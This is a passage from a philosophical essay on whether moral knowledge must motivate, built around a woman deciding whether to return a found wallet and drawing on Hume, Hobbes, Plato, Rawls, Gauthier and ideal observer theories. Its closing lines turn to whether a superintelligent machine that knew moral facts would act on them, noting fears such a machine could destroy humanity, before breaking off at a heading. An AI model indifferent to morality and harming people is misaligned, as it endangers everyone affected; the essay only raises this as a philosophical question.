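If externalism is true, Mara can judge that she ought to return the wallet, lack the desire to do right that moves many people to act on such judgements, and keep the money because it will clear her debt. She need not forget anything, avoid thinking about the owner, or be confused about what "ought" means. She could still know exactly what that desire would lead other people to do.

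To extend the claim from judgement to knowledge, an externalist has to add that whatever turns Mara's judgement into knowledge, such as its truth and the evidence for it, brings no motivation of its own. The addition is needed because someone could hold, as Plato did on Mackie's reading, that people can be indifferent to a mere opinion about the good but not to knowledge of it. It is easy to accept. If a witness confirms that the owner dropped the wallet by accident, Mara has better grounds for her judgement, but these alone do not seem enough to make her want to give it back.

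### The knave, the Foole and the ring

Philosophers described people like this long before anyone used the word "externalism". In the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume introduces a "sensible knave" who understands that no society could survive without respect for property, and that honesty is usually the best policy. But the knave thinks an occasional dishonest act will add a good deal to his fortune without doing society much harm, so he keeps to the general rule and takes advantage of the exceptions. Hume admits that it would be hard to find an answer to satisfy the knave. He says that a man whose heart does not "rebel" against such a policy has lost a considerable motive to virtue.

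On this description the knave lacks a feeling, but he seems to know everything an honest man knows. Hume calls the knave's thefts "iniquity" but does not say whether the knave himself judges them to be wrong. If Radcliffe is right that Hume counted a belief as a moral judgement only when a sentiment helped cause it, a knave who felt no disapproval would not be making moral judgements. Hume also thought everybody has some benevolence, perhaps too weak to move a finger, so the knave might have a slight moral motive that his love of profit outweighs.

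In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* in *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes answers the Foole, who says there is no such thing as justice. By Hobbes's account, the Foole accepts that people make covenants and sometimes break them, and that breaking them is called "injustice". He only asks whether injustice might sometimes agree with the reason by which each man pursues his own good. He may be using "injustice" in Hare's inverted commas, to mean what other people call unjust, or he may understand that an act is unjust and see no reason to care. Either way, he can tell just acts from unjust ones, and only the prospect of benefit moves him.

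In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon reports a common opinion about how justice began. People think it is good to do wrong and bad to suffer it, but that the harm of suffering it outweighs the benefit of doing it. Most of them cannot do wrong without also suffering it, so they agree to give up both. Glaucon then tells the story of a shepherd, usually called Gyges, who finds that he becomes invisible when he turns his ring inwards. Gyges gets himself sent to the court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would steal whatever they liked from the market.

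Plato tells us what Gyges wants but hardly anything about his moral beliefs. The just man is more relevant to externalism, because he presumably knows that stealing is unjust and still knows it once he has the ring. If Glaucon is right, only the fear of punishment and disgrace had kept him honest. Socrates, according to Moehler's *Contractarianism*, thinks instead that people who know what is good will act out of love for it. An externalist can say that this is true of only some people.

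Even a simple internalist could accept Glaucon's prediction, because the just man might steal with some reluctance. The ring removes the danger of stealing but not the attraction of the goods, so the wallet containing only photographs is a better test.

### Moral knowledge as information about risk

Without a magic ring, a prudent person has to estimate her chance of being caught. Suppose exposure would cost Mara 3,000, including the money she would have to give back. The expected value of keeping the 400 is 400 − 3,000p, where p is the probability of exposure.

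| Chance of exposure | Expected cost of exposure | Expected value of keeping the 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 150 | +250 |
| 12.5 per cent | 375 | +25 |
| 13.3 per cent | 400 | 0 |
| 20 per cent | 600 | −200 |

Suppose Mara at first puts the chance of being reported at 5 per cent and intends to keep the money. She then judges that keeping it would be wrong. She knows that people are more likely to report an act if they think it wrong, and that her moral opinions usually match theirs, so she raises her estimate to 20 per cent and returns the wallet. Her moral judgement has changed what she does, although she has no desire to do right and no sympathy for the owner.

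She might even pay for moral knowledge. Suppose people in her town pursue serious wrongs but overlook most minor ones, so her chance of exposure is 20 per cent if keeping the money is a serious wrong and 5 per cent if it is a minor one. If she thinks the two equally likely, her overall chance of exposure is 12.5 per cent, and she can expect to gain 25 by keeping the money. If she first finds out how wrong keeping it is, she will return it if the wrong is serious and keep it if the wrong is minor, for an average gain of 125. That knowledge would therefore be worth up to 100 to her.

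She needs to predict how other people will react. If her neighbours all thought it harmless to keep lost money, its wrongness would not put her in danger, while doing something harmless would be risky if they condemned it, even though it was not wrong. When she does not already know what they think, an act's wrongness is useful evidence of how they will react. It may be most useful with an unfamiliar kind of act, when asking whether the act is wrong is a quick way to predict what people who care about morality will say.

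Hobbes answered the Foole by appealing to a much larger risk. A man who breaks his covenants can remain in society only because other people fail to see what he is like, and he cannot reasonably rely on their mistakes. Even a breach that happens to turn out well was unwise. This argument is persuasive when exposure would mean exile or death. Even with a 5 per cent chance of exposure, Mara ought prudentially to return the wallet if exposure would cost her more than 8,000. But the argument doesn't show that every wrong act is imprudent, because the possible loss is sometimes small.

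Hume adds that knaves who plan to cheat in moderation often meet a temptation they cannot resist, and then lose everybody's trust. Repeated cheating is risky even for people with good self-control. If Mara took twenty independent 5 per cent risks of exposure, she would have about a 64 per cent chance of being exposed at least once. A careful knave could cheat less often for this reason.

Hume finally answers that even successful knaves are "the greatest dupes", because they give up the satisfaction of looking back on their own conduct. Only people who mind having been dishonest would feel this loss, so it gives Mara no reason to change if she is indifferent. But Hume also asks which desires a man would choose if he could shape his own character, and recommends benevolence because it is pleasant in itself and sure to win goodwill. If he is correct, Mara may have a prudential reason to acquire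 motives that would later stop her from acting on prudence alone.

### Doing what one judges right for other reasons

When Mara returns the wallet because keeping it is too risky, she is like someone who returns it only for a reward. Sneddon calls this an alternative motivation case. He contrasts it with a failure case, in which someone judges that she ought to act and does not. Internalists often explain failures by saying the person is depressed or irrational. Sneddon argues these explanations do not fit alternative motivation cases. Mara may be cheerful, clear-headed and doing what she thinks she ought to do.

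Externalists can explain Mara's conduct by saying that the risk influenced her and her judgement did not. An internalist can reply that she is like the gangster who wanted money but killed for revenge. She may have a moral motive to return the wallet even though only her fear of exposure causes her to do it. Sneddon's cases are therefore stronger evidence about what causes people's actions than about what motives they have.

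In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly discusses Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is profitable. She asks us to imagine that an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right actions. She thinks it would still be an accident that the grocer did right, since his reasons would have nothing to do with what makes fair pricing right. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a good novel. Hobbes similarly distinguished a man's actions from his character. In his view, a man whose "apparent benefit" determines his will may do nothing unjust, which makes him guiltless but not just.

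If Mara lived in the world of the invisible hand, she would always do what was right without any moral motive, so she could meet the requirement to keep moral properties out of her motivation.

### Moral motives without a moral judgement

Mara may lack any desire to do what is right without being purely prudent. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes that this is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to turn him in. When the opportunity comes, he can't, and he concludes that he is weak-willed and bad.

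Arpaly thinks Huck is reluctant to betray Jim largely because, as they travel together, he keeps noticing that Jim is a person much like himself, although he never stops to think about it. She prefers this to the explanation that Huck is soft-hearted and cannot bear to see a man in chains. On her reading, the feature that makes it right to help Jim also moves Huck to help him, even though Huck believes he is doing wrong.

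Huck's case isn't a counterexample to simple internalism, since he has some motivation to turn Jim in. But it shows that a right-making feature might move someone who has reached the opposite moral verdict. Readers can doubt whether Twain's Huck is like this, because near the end of the novel he goes along with Tom Sawyer's absurd plan, which keeps Jim locked up longer than necessary. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth: You Can't Have It Both Ways*, says her view does not depend on how we interpret a fictional character. In a less dramatic case she describes, Ted thinks drinking is immoral and says he does not care much about morality, but he wants his friends to be happy. When his friend Clarissa is having a crisis, he buys her a drink because it will help her to talk.

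In the same paper, Arpaly proposes a test for telling de dicto from de re moral motivation. Two people, Diana de Dicto and Deirdre de Rey, have always rightly refused to do a certain thing. Then somebody convinces them that morality requires it. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre still refuses and might say that if refusing is wrong, she does not want to be right.

Mara would need to pass two versions of this test. In the first, someone convinces her that she morally ought to keep the wallet, and nothing else changes. If she becomes less inclined to return it, she must have had some desire to do right. In the second, someone tells her that the owner will go hungry without the money. If she becomes more inclined to return it while her interests and moral opinions stay the same, she must care about the owner. An agent who acts on prudence alone would be unaffected both times. The second version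 is difficult to carry out, because the news would probably also make Mara think that keeping the money was more wrong.

#### Intuitions that contradict beliefs

In *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, Kauppinen (2013) argues that internalists are right about moral intuitions and externalists are right about moral beliefs. He compares intuitions to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equally long lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Similarly, a utilitarian may believe it is right to kill one healthy person and use his organs to save five others, but the killing may still strike him as wrong.

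Kauppinen thinks that moral intuitions motivate people because they consist of emotions, and that different intuitions motivate in different ways. Mara may want to hide if it strikes her that she has done something depraved, but to make amends if it strikes her that she has been unjust. An intuition also inclines her to form the matching belief. The belief and the motive then occur together because the intuition causes both, even though the belief does not produce the motive.

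Mara could therefore know that she ought to return the wallet and be unmoved if she lacked the intuition and had instead inferred this from her other moral beliefs or taken someone's word for it. Kauppinen adds that whether she can be unmoved and still rational depends on how well she understands the moral concepts in her belief. If she has a firm grasp of them, he calls her belief transparent and agrees with Smith that she is either motivated to act on it or practically irrational. If she only partly understands them, like the people Sawyer describes, her belief is opaque, and she can be both unmoved and rational.

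On this view, a rational and unmoved Mara might depend on other people for much of her moral knowledge. Kauppinen suggests that psychopaths may have to rely on others' testimony for their moral beliefs to be justified, or even for their moral words to refer to the right things. Externalists usually imagine an amoralist who understands morality better than that. Mara's indifference might also be temporary, since people do not choose when to have intuitions. A photograph in the wallet could suddenly make keeping the wallet seem wrong to her, and she might act on that impression before she thought about her debt.

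People sometimes seem to have moral intuitions without any feeling or motivation, for instance when they read another story about a runaway trolley. Kauppinen replies that they either have an emotion too calm to notice, or have no intuition but only an inclination to judge, which comes from emotions they have in similar cases. The first reply makes his theory hard to test, and in the second he concedes that something very like a moral intuition can occur without motivating anyone. His wider suggestion, that different kinds of moral thought may motivate differently, does not depend on these replies. Sackris (2021), in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, similarly doubts that people's moral judgements about themselves all have the same connection with motivation.

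#### Beliefs that sometimes motivate by themselves

Shafer-Landau holds that a moral belief can also motivate somebody without the help of a desire, but does not always do so.

If he is right, Mara's belief that she ought to return the wallet might move her even if she had no desire to do right, no sympathy for the owner and no moral emotions. *Rationalist realism and constructivist accounts of morality* (2005), a review essay on his book *Moral Realism*, argues that reasons must be capable of governing the choices of rational agents, so moral judgements must be capable of motivating people. A capacity can go unused, so Mara might remain unmoved. But Shafer-Landau gives no general rule for predicting when a moral belief will motivate her. Only an externalist who also accepts the Humean theory can be sure that her belief won't motivate her as long as she lacks the relevant desires.

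### Does knowing one's own interests have to motivate?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's judgements about what is good for them, like their moral judgements, typically motivate them. If Mara could know that returning the wallet is right and not care, she might also know that keeping it is good for her and not care.

Arpaly observes that a huge number of people think they should go to the gym but hardly ever go. Most of them probably feel some inclination to go, but we can easily imagine a man who knows that exercise would give him ten more healthy years and has no inclination to exercise. If such a man is possible, prudential judgements motivate only contingently, as Zangwill's remarks about Mozart suggested. Hume held the related view that people must already have some "original propensity", such as avarice or benevolence, before self-love has anything to pursue.

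Michael Huemer, in an essay based on his book *Ethical Intuitionism*, also treats moral and prudential judgements alike, but he thinks both can move people without a desire. Someone who wants a slice of chocolate cake may refuse it because she judges it bad for her, and someone who wants to keep a wallet may return it because she judges that keeping it would be unjust. Anyone who accepts that prudential judgements can move people without a desire needs a reason to deny that moral judgements can too.

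One possible reason is that a person's good depends on what she wants, so a judgement about her own good is partly a judgement about her desires. But she may not have those desires yet. A woman of 20 may know that she will want a good pension at 70 but have no interest in one now. Her judgement is about a desire, but it does not follow that she has a motive to start saving.

Huemer also questions whether future desires can explain what is prudent. It is rational for a student to skip a party tonight because she would regret failing tomorrow's test. But it was also rational for Odysseus to have himself tied to the mast, although he knew the Sirens would make him want to sail towards them. Huemer concludes that prudence depends on what is objectively good. A purely prudent person can accept this and say that drowning would have been bad for Odysseus, whatever he came to want. But she then has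 to explain why a judgement about her own good necessarily motivates her and a judgement about her duty does not.

She might fall back on the claim that only overall verdicts about what to do are necessarily connected with motivation. If Mara has made her own interests her standard for deciding what to do, then judging that it would be best for her to keep the wallet leads her to conclude that she should keep it, and this conclusion moves her. Her moral judgements do not lead to overall verdicts, so they do not move her in this way. This difference between prudence and morality is coherent, but it depends on the standard Mara has adopted. Moral judgements would motivate someone who had made morality her standard, while prudential ones might not.

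### Choosing which "ought" to follow

An agent can be motivated by both morality and prudence and still have to decide which to follow. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) accepts Timothy Williamson's view that there are mind-independent facts about what we ought to do and that we know many of them. But he argues that knowing them does not settle what to do.

Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five. Clarke-Doane says there will also be a rival property, which he calls "oughtTwin", and that we oughtTwin not to kill the one. Someone who knew both facts would still have to decide whether to do what she ought to do or what she oughtTwin to do. Pointing out that we ought to do what we ought would not help her, because we also oughtTwin to do what we oughtTwin.

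Externalists may think they have already allowed for this, because they accept that people can know what they ought to do without being motivated to do it. Clarke-Doane replies that his argument is about deliberation. Mara might have equally strong desires to do right and to clear her debt, and still be asking herself what to do. Or she might have no moral motive and have already made up her mind.

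The same argument applies to prudence. Keeping the wallet might be good for Mara this year but bad for her over her whole life, and knowing both facts would not settle which to act on. Clarke-Doane thinks deliberation ends in something other than knowledge, such as an intention.

Some philosophers would say there is no gap, because asking what I ought to do is the same as asking what to do. Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma. If the claim that knowledge settles what to do states a fact, then there is also a fact about what "settlesTwin" it, and we can ask which to follow. If the claim expresses a practical commitment, then a commitment has ended the deliberation, which is his own view. A critic may still object that nobody wonders whether to do what she oughtTwin to do. But people do wonder whether to follow morality or their own interests, so Mara's problem does not depend on an invented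 property.

Clarke-Doane also doubts that we need moral knowledge to decide what to do. To decide to help a drowning child, we need to know that he is drowning and that we can help him, but we may not need to know that helping would be good. If so, a kind person could obey an instruction to keep moral properties out of her deliberation and behave exactly as before. She would return the wallet because somebody else needed the money. To make her deliberate on prudential grounds alone, the instruction would also have to exclude right-making features, such as another person's need, except where they affected her own interests.

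### Can prudence justify acting wrongly?

Externalism explains how Mara could know that keeping the wallet is wrong and not care. It does not settle whether she has good enough reason to keep it. Moral rationalism, in the form discussed so far, is the view that anyone who has an obligation has a reason to fulfil it. Kauppinen uses a stronger version, on which that person has most reason to fulfil it. Moral anti-rationalists deny the stronger claim, and some also deny the weaker one. They think that a person can have sufficient reason to do something morally wrong, meaning that the reasons against it do not defeat her reasons for it.

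This is independent of the dispute about motivation. An externalist who accepts the stronger version can say that Mara knows her obligation, is unmoved by it, and is making a serious mistake about what she has most reason to do. An internalist who rejects that version can say that her judgement gives her some motivation to return the wallet, but that she has sufficient reason to resist that motivation.

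David Copp holds that moral reasons do not necessarily override other kinds of reasons, including prudential ones. Suppose Mara has promised to meet a friend, but on the way she gets a single chance to secure her own good health for decades, and taking it means missing the meeting. It would be reasonable to take the chance. But most people would also say that breaking a minor promise for something so important is not wrong, so the example doesn't show that prudence can justify acting wrongly.

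The act has to remain wrong despite what the agent stands to gain. Suppose Mara can get the last place in a medical trial only by forging a letter, and a stranger who needs the treatment just as much will lose the place. An anti-rationalist can say that the forgery wrongs the stranger but that Mara has sufficient reason to protect her own health. A rationalist can reply that we would blame her for the forgery, and appeal to a link between blame and reasons like the one Skorupski used to test Patrick. The anti-rationalist has to reject that link, perhaps by saying that we can fairly blame people for violating one another's rights even when they had sufficient reason to do so.

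When Hobbes's Foole asked whether injustice could agree with reason, he was asking for a justification. Hobbes shared the Foole's assumption that reason serves a person's own good, so he had to argue that injustice does not benefit the unjust. A rationalist who rejects this assumption can admit that it sometimes does and still hold that reason forbids injustice.

Even if anti-rationalism is true, it does not justify everything a purely prudent person would do. Anti-rationalists say that self-interest is sometimes a sufficient reason to act wrongly, perhaps when the agent's health or home is at stake. If Mara were purely prudent, she would throw away the widower's photographs to save herself ten steps to the letterbox, as long as nobody could find out. An anti-rationalist can consistently say that saving ten steps is not a sufficient reason to do that. To justify it, Mara would have to appeal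 to rational egoism, the view that only her own good gives her reason to act, and externalism does not support that view.

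## Theories that need choosers unmoved by morality

Some philosophers define what is just, what is right or what is good for a person as whatever certain idealised people would choose. Such a definition can fail if moral truths already guide those people's choices, so these philosophers have a use for agents whom morality does not move.

Suppose an act is right if and only if an ideal observer would favour it. As Kawall explains, on such a theory the act is right because the observer favours it, and he does not detect a rightness it already had. Now suppose he knows every moral fact and favours exactly the acts he knows to be right. If returning Mara's wallet is right, he knows this and favours returning it, which makes it right. If returning it is not right, he knows that and does not favour it, which makes it not right. Both answers fit the definition, so we cannot use it to work out which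 is correct. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, concludes more generally that nobody can define the observer's conditions as the ones in which he gets the right results.

Defining what is good for Mara by what an idealised adviser wants for her can go wrong even if the definition isn't circular. What is good for Mara concerns her interests, but the adviser may want her to return the wallet because it is her duty. The definition would then describe something other than what is good for her. Whether internalism is true matters much more to this problem than to the circularity.

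### Rawls's parties

In *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971, revised edition 1999), Rawls identifies the principles of justice with those that free and rational people would agree on from an "original position" of equality. The principles apply to a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economic system. Rawls puts the people who make the agreement, whom he calls "parties", behind a veil of ignorance, which hides any fact they could use to favour themselves.

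| | What the parties have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | General facts about politics, economics and human psychology; the fact that each of them has some plan of life | Their own class, abilities, generation and attitude to risk; the state of their society; the content of their plans and of their moral and religious convictions |
| Wants | As many "primary goods" as possible, such as liberties, opportunities and wealth, which are useful whatever their plans turn out to be; similar liberties for their descendants | Any interest in one another's interests; envy, affection or rancour towards one another |
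| Sense of justice | The capacity to keep to whatever principles they agree on | Any particular conception of justice to apply while they choose |

The last row shows how Rawls avoids the circle. He says that if the parties applied a conception of justice while choosing, this would defeat the point of his assumption about their motives. But they also have to trust one another to keep the agreement, so he gives them a "purely formal" sense of justice. They will comply with whatever principles they choose, so this motive cannot favour one set over another.

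Rawls also makes the stipulation because he wants to start from widely accepted premises, which means keeping controversial ethical ideas out of his account of rationality. Another reason is that he wants a definite result. If the parties were benevolent and fully informed, he would have to say how strong their benevolence was, and he thinks the complications would be insurmountable. He claims that ignorance and mutual disinterest together achieve much the same purpose as benevolence.

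Suppose, for example, that Mara is helping to write her town's rule about lost wallets, and does not know whether she will one day find a wallet or lose one. Finding a wallet and keeping it is worth 400, but losing one costs 500, because the owner also has to replace his cards. Every wallet found is one that somebody lost, so she treats the two positions as equally likely. On average, she can expect to lose 50 if finders may keep wallets and nothing if they must return them. She therefore votes for returning them, although she cares about nobody else in the town. Rawls's parties choose principles for a whole society, and he doesn't let them assume equal chances just because they lack information. But they too must consider every position, since any of them could be their own.

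#### Why this is not egoism

Rawls assumes only that the parties take no interest in one another's interests. This doesn't make them egoists in his sense, who have only certain kinds of interests, such as wealth, prestige and domination. The parties may have interests of any kind, and they may care about third parties. When the veil of ignorance lifts, one of them might turn out to be a monk, and another might have spent her life campaigning for prisoners.

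He also denies that people who live by the principles must be like the parties who chose them. The principles require people to respect others' rights and claims, and a person with a sense of justice normally has an effective desire to do so. Parents use a similar method when they let one child cut the cake and the other choose the first slice. The method gives a fair result even if both children are greedy, but using it does not make them greedy.

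The parties would not choose egoism as a principle either. If everyone may pursue their own aims as they please, there is no way to rank competing claims, and the outcome depends on force and cunning. Rawls treats this as what the parties would be left with if they failed to agree.

#### What the parties could know about justice

Simple internalism is compatible with the parties' disinterest, because behind the veil they do not know their own moral convictions. They protect liberty of conscience because they know they may have obligations that they would refuse to compromise.

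The dispute about motivation makes no difference to Rawls as far as the circularity is concerned. Externalism would allow a party to know what justice requires without caring about it. But on Rawls's theory, what is just depends on what the parties would choose, so a party could not consult the facts about justice before choosing. She could discover them only by working out what she and the others would choose on other grounds.

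It matters more to readers who try to reason as the parties do. Rawls says anybody can take up the original position at any time by observing its restrictions, but he accepts that our own inclinations will probably influence us when we try. Mara cannot forget that she thinks slavery is wrong. She can only refuse to use that belief as a premise. If simple internalism is true, she will still be somewhat motivated to oppose slavery, and this may make the permitted arguments against it seem stronger to her than they are.

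### Gauthier's bargainers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier took on the harder task of deriving morality, in a phrase that Moehler quotes, as a "rational constraint from the non-moral premisses of rational choice". His bargainers have no veil of ignorance, so they know who they are, what they want and what they can offer. Each accepts limits on his own conduct to benefit from other people's co-operation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, people like this want to justify themselves to others only because it helps them get what they want.

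If the bargainers already wanted to be just, Gauthier would be assuming part of what he hoped to derive. He would also have no answer to Hobbes's Foole, who asks what reason he has to be just when injustice would benefit him.

Moral motives could also distort the bargain. Suppose Mara can earn 300 alone and Tom can earn 100, but together they can earn 1,000. If they share the extra 600 equally, Mara gets 600 and Tom gets 400. But Tom may settle for 250 if he thinks it is wrong to press his own claims. Principles modelled on that agreement would exploit his scruples, and a bargainer without them would have no reason to accept Tom's share.

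Excluding moral motives does not make the result fair, however. Rawls discusses a case in which R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians. Matthew, a trumpeter, prefers both of them playing at once to neither playing, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence. Braithwaite's method gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17, because Matthew can threaten to play regardless of what Luke does. Rawls concludes that we cannot discover what is fair by taking people's preferences and circumstances as given and working out how they would bargain. A follower of Gauthier can reply that Gauthier has to persuade people with such advantages too, and that they would have no reason to accept terms that ignored those advantages.

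Real people bring moral opinions to a bargain, and if simple internalism is true, some of those opinions come with moral motives. To get purely non-moral preferences, Gauthier would have to imagine bargainers without such opinions or disregard the preferences that come from them. For example, he could ask what Tom would accept if Tom did not mind pressing his claims. On Gauthier's theory, the agreement is supposed to explain moral facts, so bargainers without moral opinions would not be ignorant of any facts it explains.

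Externalists can allow the bargainers to keep their moral opinions, provided that the bargainers are as indifferent to those opinions as Patrick is to his. But the opinions might still affect the terms. A bargainer who thinks their own offer is unjust may improve it for fear that the other side will also think it unjust and refuse. To prevent morality from affecting the bargain at all, Gauthier would have to ensure that no bargainer cared about it or expected anyone else to.

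#### Choosers who want to justify themselves

T. M. Scanlon gives his choosers a moral motive but still tries to avoid circularity. He holds that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his choosers know their own circumstances and value justifying themselves to one another for its own sake.

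This would be circular if people could reject a principle because the acts it permits are wrong. It need not be circular if they have to cite something else, such as the burdens the principle would impose on them. Avoiding circularity therefore means ruling out appeals to wrongness as grounds for rejection, but it does not always mean ruling out moral motivation.

But in Scanlon's theory, people may also object that a principle disrespects them, for instance by distributing burdens by race. A critic can ask whether we could recognise this disrespect without already making a moral judgement. Gauthier would instead object that the theory gives no reason to someone who doesn't want to justify herself to others.

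### Firth's ideal observer

In the early 1950s, Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell 2018) describes Firth's observer as omniscient, omnipercipient (able to vividly picture everything he knows), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise human. Ben-Moshe adds that the observer's omniscience covers only the non-ethical facts.

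The observer therefore knows whose wallet Mara found, how the owner will manage without the money and what Mara will spend it on, but his omniscience does not include the fact that keeping it is wrong. Firth was trying to explain what ethical words mean. If he had described the observer as knowing which acts are right, we would already need to understand "right" to follow the explanation.

The only reason for this restriction is to avoid circularity, so it applies whether or not knowing ethical facts would move the observer. If an externalist proposed an observer who knows these facts but does not react to them, we would still have to work out all his reactions from his other traits before we could say which ethical facts he knew. His ethical knowledge would therefore add nothing to the definition.

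Simple internalism hardly applies to Firth's observer, because it concerns judgements about what one ought to do oneself, and he is reacting to other people's acts. An internalist would need a wider thesis, for example that anyone who judges an act right must approve of it to some degree. If that thesis were true, any ethical beliefs the observer had could affect him strongly. He takes nobody's side and has no personal likes or grudges, so there may be little to outweigh even a faint approval.

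Restricting what the observer knows may also not be enough. An otherwise normal person would have moral opinions, even if they did not amount to knowledge. Suppose the observer disapproves of Mara only because his parents taught him that finders must return what they find. Firth's definition would then make the parents' opinion part of the standard of right and wrong. Firth must therefore keep the observer's ethical beliefs, as well as his ethical knowledge, from influencing his reactions.

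#### Adding benevolence

Firth also left out love and compassion. In a passage Campbell quotes, he doubts that they make a man a better moral judge, since their value to a judge seems to lie in the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them. He did not think that including them would be a logical mistake. Campbell disagrees with Firth's doubt and builds his own theory around a benevolent observer, although he notes that critics have called such theories viciously circular.

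Whether they are depends on what benevolence means. Campbell defines it as an impartial care for the welfare of conscious creatures, which does not mention rightness. If it meant wanting whatever is morally best, the circularity would be obvious. His observer can respond to the distress of the wallet's owner without any opinion about whether Mara is doing wrong. The definition therefore has to exclude moral judgement, but not every concern for right-making features.

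A critic may ask why the observer should be benevolent rather than cruel. If the answer is that benevolence is morally better, the philosopher has used a moral judgement to choose the definition, even though the definition does not contain one. This is not a vicious circle, since lexicographers also rely on their knowledge of a word when they define it. But it means the theory cannot justify morality to somebody who accepts no moral judgements.

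#### Why the observer's verdict should matter to us

Firth said that "any plausible description of an ideal observer will be a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that this leaves unclear why the decisions of someone so remote should bind or motivate us. Mara might not care even if she believed that such an observer would condemn her. Firth's theory therefore fits well with externalism about ordinary people, though his definition of the observer does not depend on externalism.

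Ben-Moshe prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imaginary judge whom people construct from their experience of judging others and being judged by them. Smith thought we consult this spectator because we want to deserve praise as well as receive it. That desire gives us a motive to follow his verdicts, but an externalist will point out that somebody might lack it.

### The adviser who knows what is good for you

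Richard Brandt and Peter Railton used an idealised chooser to explain what is good for a person. They appealed to what she would want if she were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. In Railton's version, this idealised self considers what to want for her actual self, like the adviser in Michael Smith's account of rightness.

These accounts tie a person's good to something she could care about. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) quotes Railton, who calls a conception of someone's good "intolerably alienated" if it allows that she might see nothing attractive in that good even when rational and aware. This view, existence internalism about prudential value, concerns what can be good for someone and does not imply that moral judgements motivate anybody.

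#### The problem of self-sacrifice

Suppose Mara could give a kidney to a stranger. The operation would leave her in pain for months, and she would get nothing in return. Her fully informed adviser can picture exactly what the stranger's life on dialysis is like, judges that she ought to donate, and wants this more than anything else for her. The theory then leads to a strange conclusion:

1. What is best for Mara is whatever her adviser most wants for her.
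2. Her adviser most wants her to donate the kidney.
3. So donating is best for Mara.
4. An act is a self-sacrifice only if something else would have been better for the agent.
5. So donating is not a self-sacrifice.

The definition faces a problem because the adviser's wishes reflect Mara's duty as well as her interests. Mark Overvold raised an objection of this kind against Brandt in 1980. The definition is not circular, because it explains what is good for Mara, and her duty may depend on something else entirely.

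Internalism makes this problem hard to avoid. If realists are right, a fully informed adviser presumably knows the moral facts. She is considering what to do in Mara's position, so simple internalism plausibly applies to her, and she has some motivation to see Mara do her duty. When Mara's interests clearly favour keeping the 400, they can outweigh a weak moral motive in the adviser, and the definition gives the right result. But when Mara has the widower's photographs and neither option affects her interests, the adviser prefers that she post them. The definition then falsely implies that posting them is better for Mara.

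If externalism is true, an adviser can know Mara's duty and be indifferent to it. But most people want to do right, and an informed version of Mara would probably keep that desire. The dispute about motivation makes the most difference here, because externalists can remove the adviser's moral motives and leave her knowledge intact, whereas simple internalists have to remove her moral judgements as well.

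#### Withholding moral information

A simple internalist could suppose that the adviser knows everything except which acts are right. But someone who knew that much would find it hard not to form a moral opinion, and even if she formed none, her pity for the stranger might make her want Mara to donate.

The missing moral information might also be relevant to Mara's good. The adviser can know that Mara would feel guilty about keeping the wallet, because that is a psychological fact. But Socrates argued, in a passage that Moehler quotes, that goodness is a kind of mental health and badness a kind of sickness. If he was right, the adviser cannot know what would harm Mara without knowing which acts are bad. The adviser can do without moral information only if doing wrong is not in itself bad for the wrongdoer, and a theory of welfare should not assume that.

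#### Restricting the adviser's desires

The theorist could instead count only the adviser's desires about Mara's own life. This rules out a general wish that strangers recover, but not a wish that Mara be someone who does her duty, because that is about her life. It may also rule out too much, since a mother's desire for her son to recover is about him, yet his recovery might be good for her too.

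Counting only what the adviser wants for Mara's own sake seems to give the right answer about the kidney, since the adviser wants the donation for the stranger's sake. But wanting something for Mara's sake looks like wanting it because it is good for her. The definition would then define what is good for her in terms of desires for what is good for her, which is circular whether or not internalism is true. To avoid this, the theorist would have to explain caring about someone without using the idea of what is good for that person.

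#### Removing the desire to do right

An externalist can stipulate an adviser who knows everything and has no moral motives, but this adviser may be too unlike Mara. If Mara has cared about honesty all her life, she could reasonably ask why the wishes of somebody who doesn't care about it should determine what is good for her. Connie Rosati's "two-tier" internalism addresses this kind of worry. Roughly, it holds that something is good for Mara only if an idealised Mara would care about it and the actual Mara, on ordinary reflection, would care about the results of that idealisation. An honest Mara might reject an adviser without moral desires on that ground, but a purely prudent Mara would have no such reason.

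Hawkins avoids the adviser by looking at how people actually respond. She describes Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, finds it depressing and sees no value in it. Writing hardly seems good in itself for Samia as she is now. Hawkins concludes that something can be a basic good in a person's life at a given time only if she responds to it positively, or would if she were aware of it. Hawkins's view does not require people to be motivated to pursue goods they do not yet have.

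This is only a necessary condition, so Mara could be glad she gave away her kidney even if the donation was not good for her. Hawkins can therefore allow for self-sacrifice, but her condition does not specify what else is needed for something to be good for a person.

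## Whether knowing moral facts would move a superintelligent machine

Ideal observers and fully informed advisers are hypothetical, but some researchers expect engineers to build a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. If internalism is true, perhaps a superintelligence that discovered what it morally ought to do would be moved to do it. People who fear that such a machine could destroy humanity usually assume that it might not be moved.

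### The orthogonality thesis

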